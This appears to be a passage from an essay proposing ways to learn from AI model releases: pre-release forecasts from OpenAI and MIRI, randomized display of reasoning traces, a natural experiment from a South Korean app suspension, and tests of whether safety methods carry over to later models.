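The most useful change would be to collect predictions before a release. OpenAI and MIRI could each write down how likely they think particular outcomes are, such as a serious incident within six months or a safety measure that fails on the new model. If their probabilities were similar, they would know in advance that the release could provide little evidence for one view over the other. Forecasts from investors and the public would make it possible to measure their surprise without relying on how they reacted.

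Researchers would also need a rule for choosing cases, such as including every model that passes a certain score on Epoch AI's index. They would then have to record the quiet releases as carefully as the dramatic ones.

Separating the effects of the channels is harder, but companies could do some of it cheaply. A developer could show full reasoning traces to a random half of its users and test whether they judge the model's abilities and mistakes more accurately than the other half. It could also open its app a month before publishing the weights, though this comparison would still mix the effect of the weights with the effects of anything else that happened that month.

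The ten-week suspension of new app downloads in South Korea offers a rough natural experiment, because the weights remained available there. Researchers could compare how people used reasoning models during those weeks in South Korea and in a similar country where the app stayed in the stores. Any difference would probably be small, because existing users kept the app and ChatGPT already had a free reasoning model.

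None of this would bear much on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim unless researchers also measured how well safety methods carry over to new models. They could develop a method using only today's models, predict how it will perform on the next generation, and test it without adjusting it. Repeating this over many generations would show whether the predictions get worse when the jump in capability is larger. Good results would still leave the last step untested, since no safe experiment includes an AI that could take over. Bad results would be more decisive, because if a method fails to carry over from one harmless model to another, there is little reason to trust it with a dangerous one.
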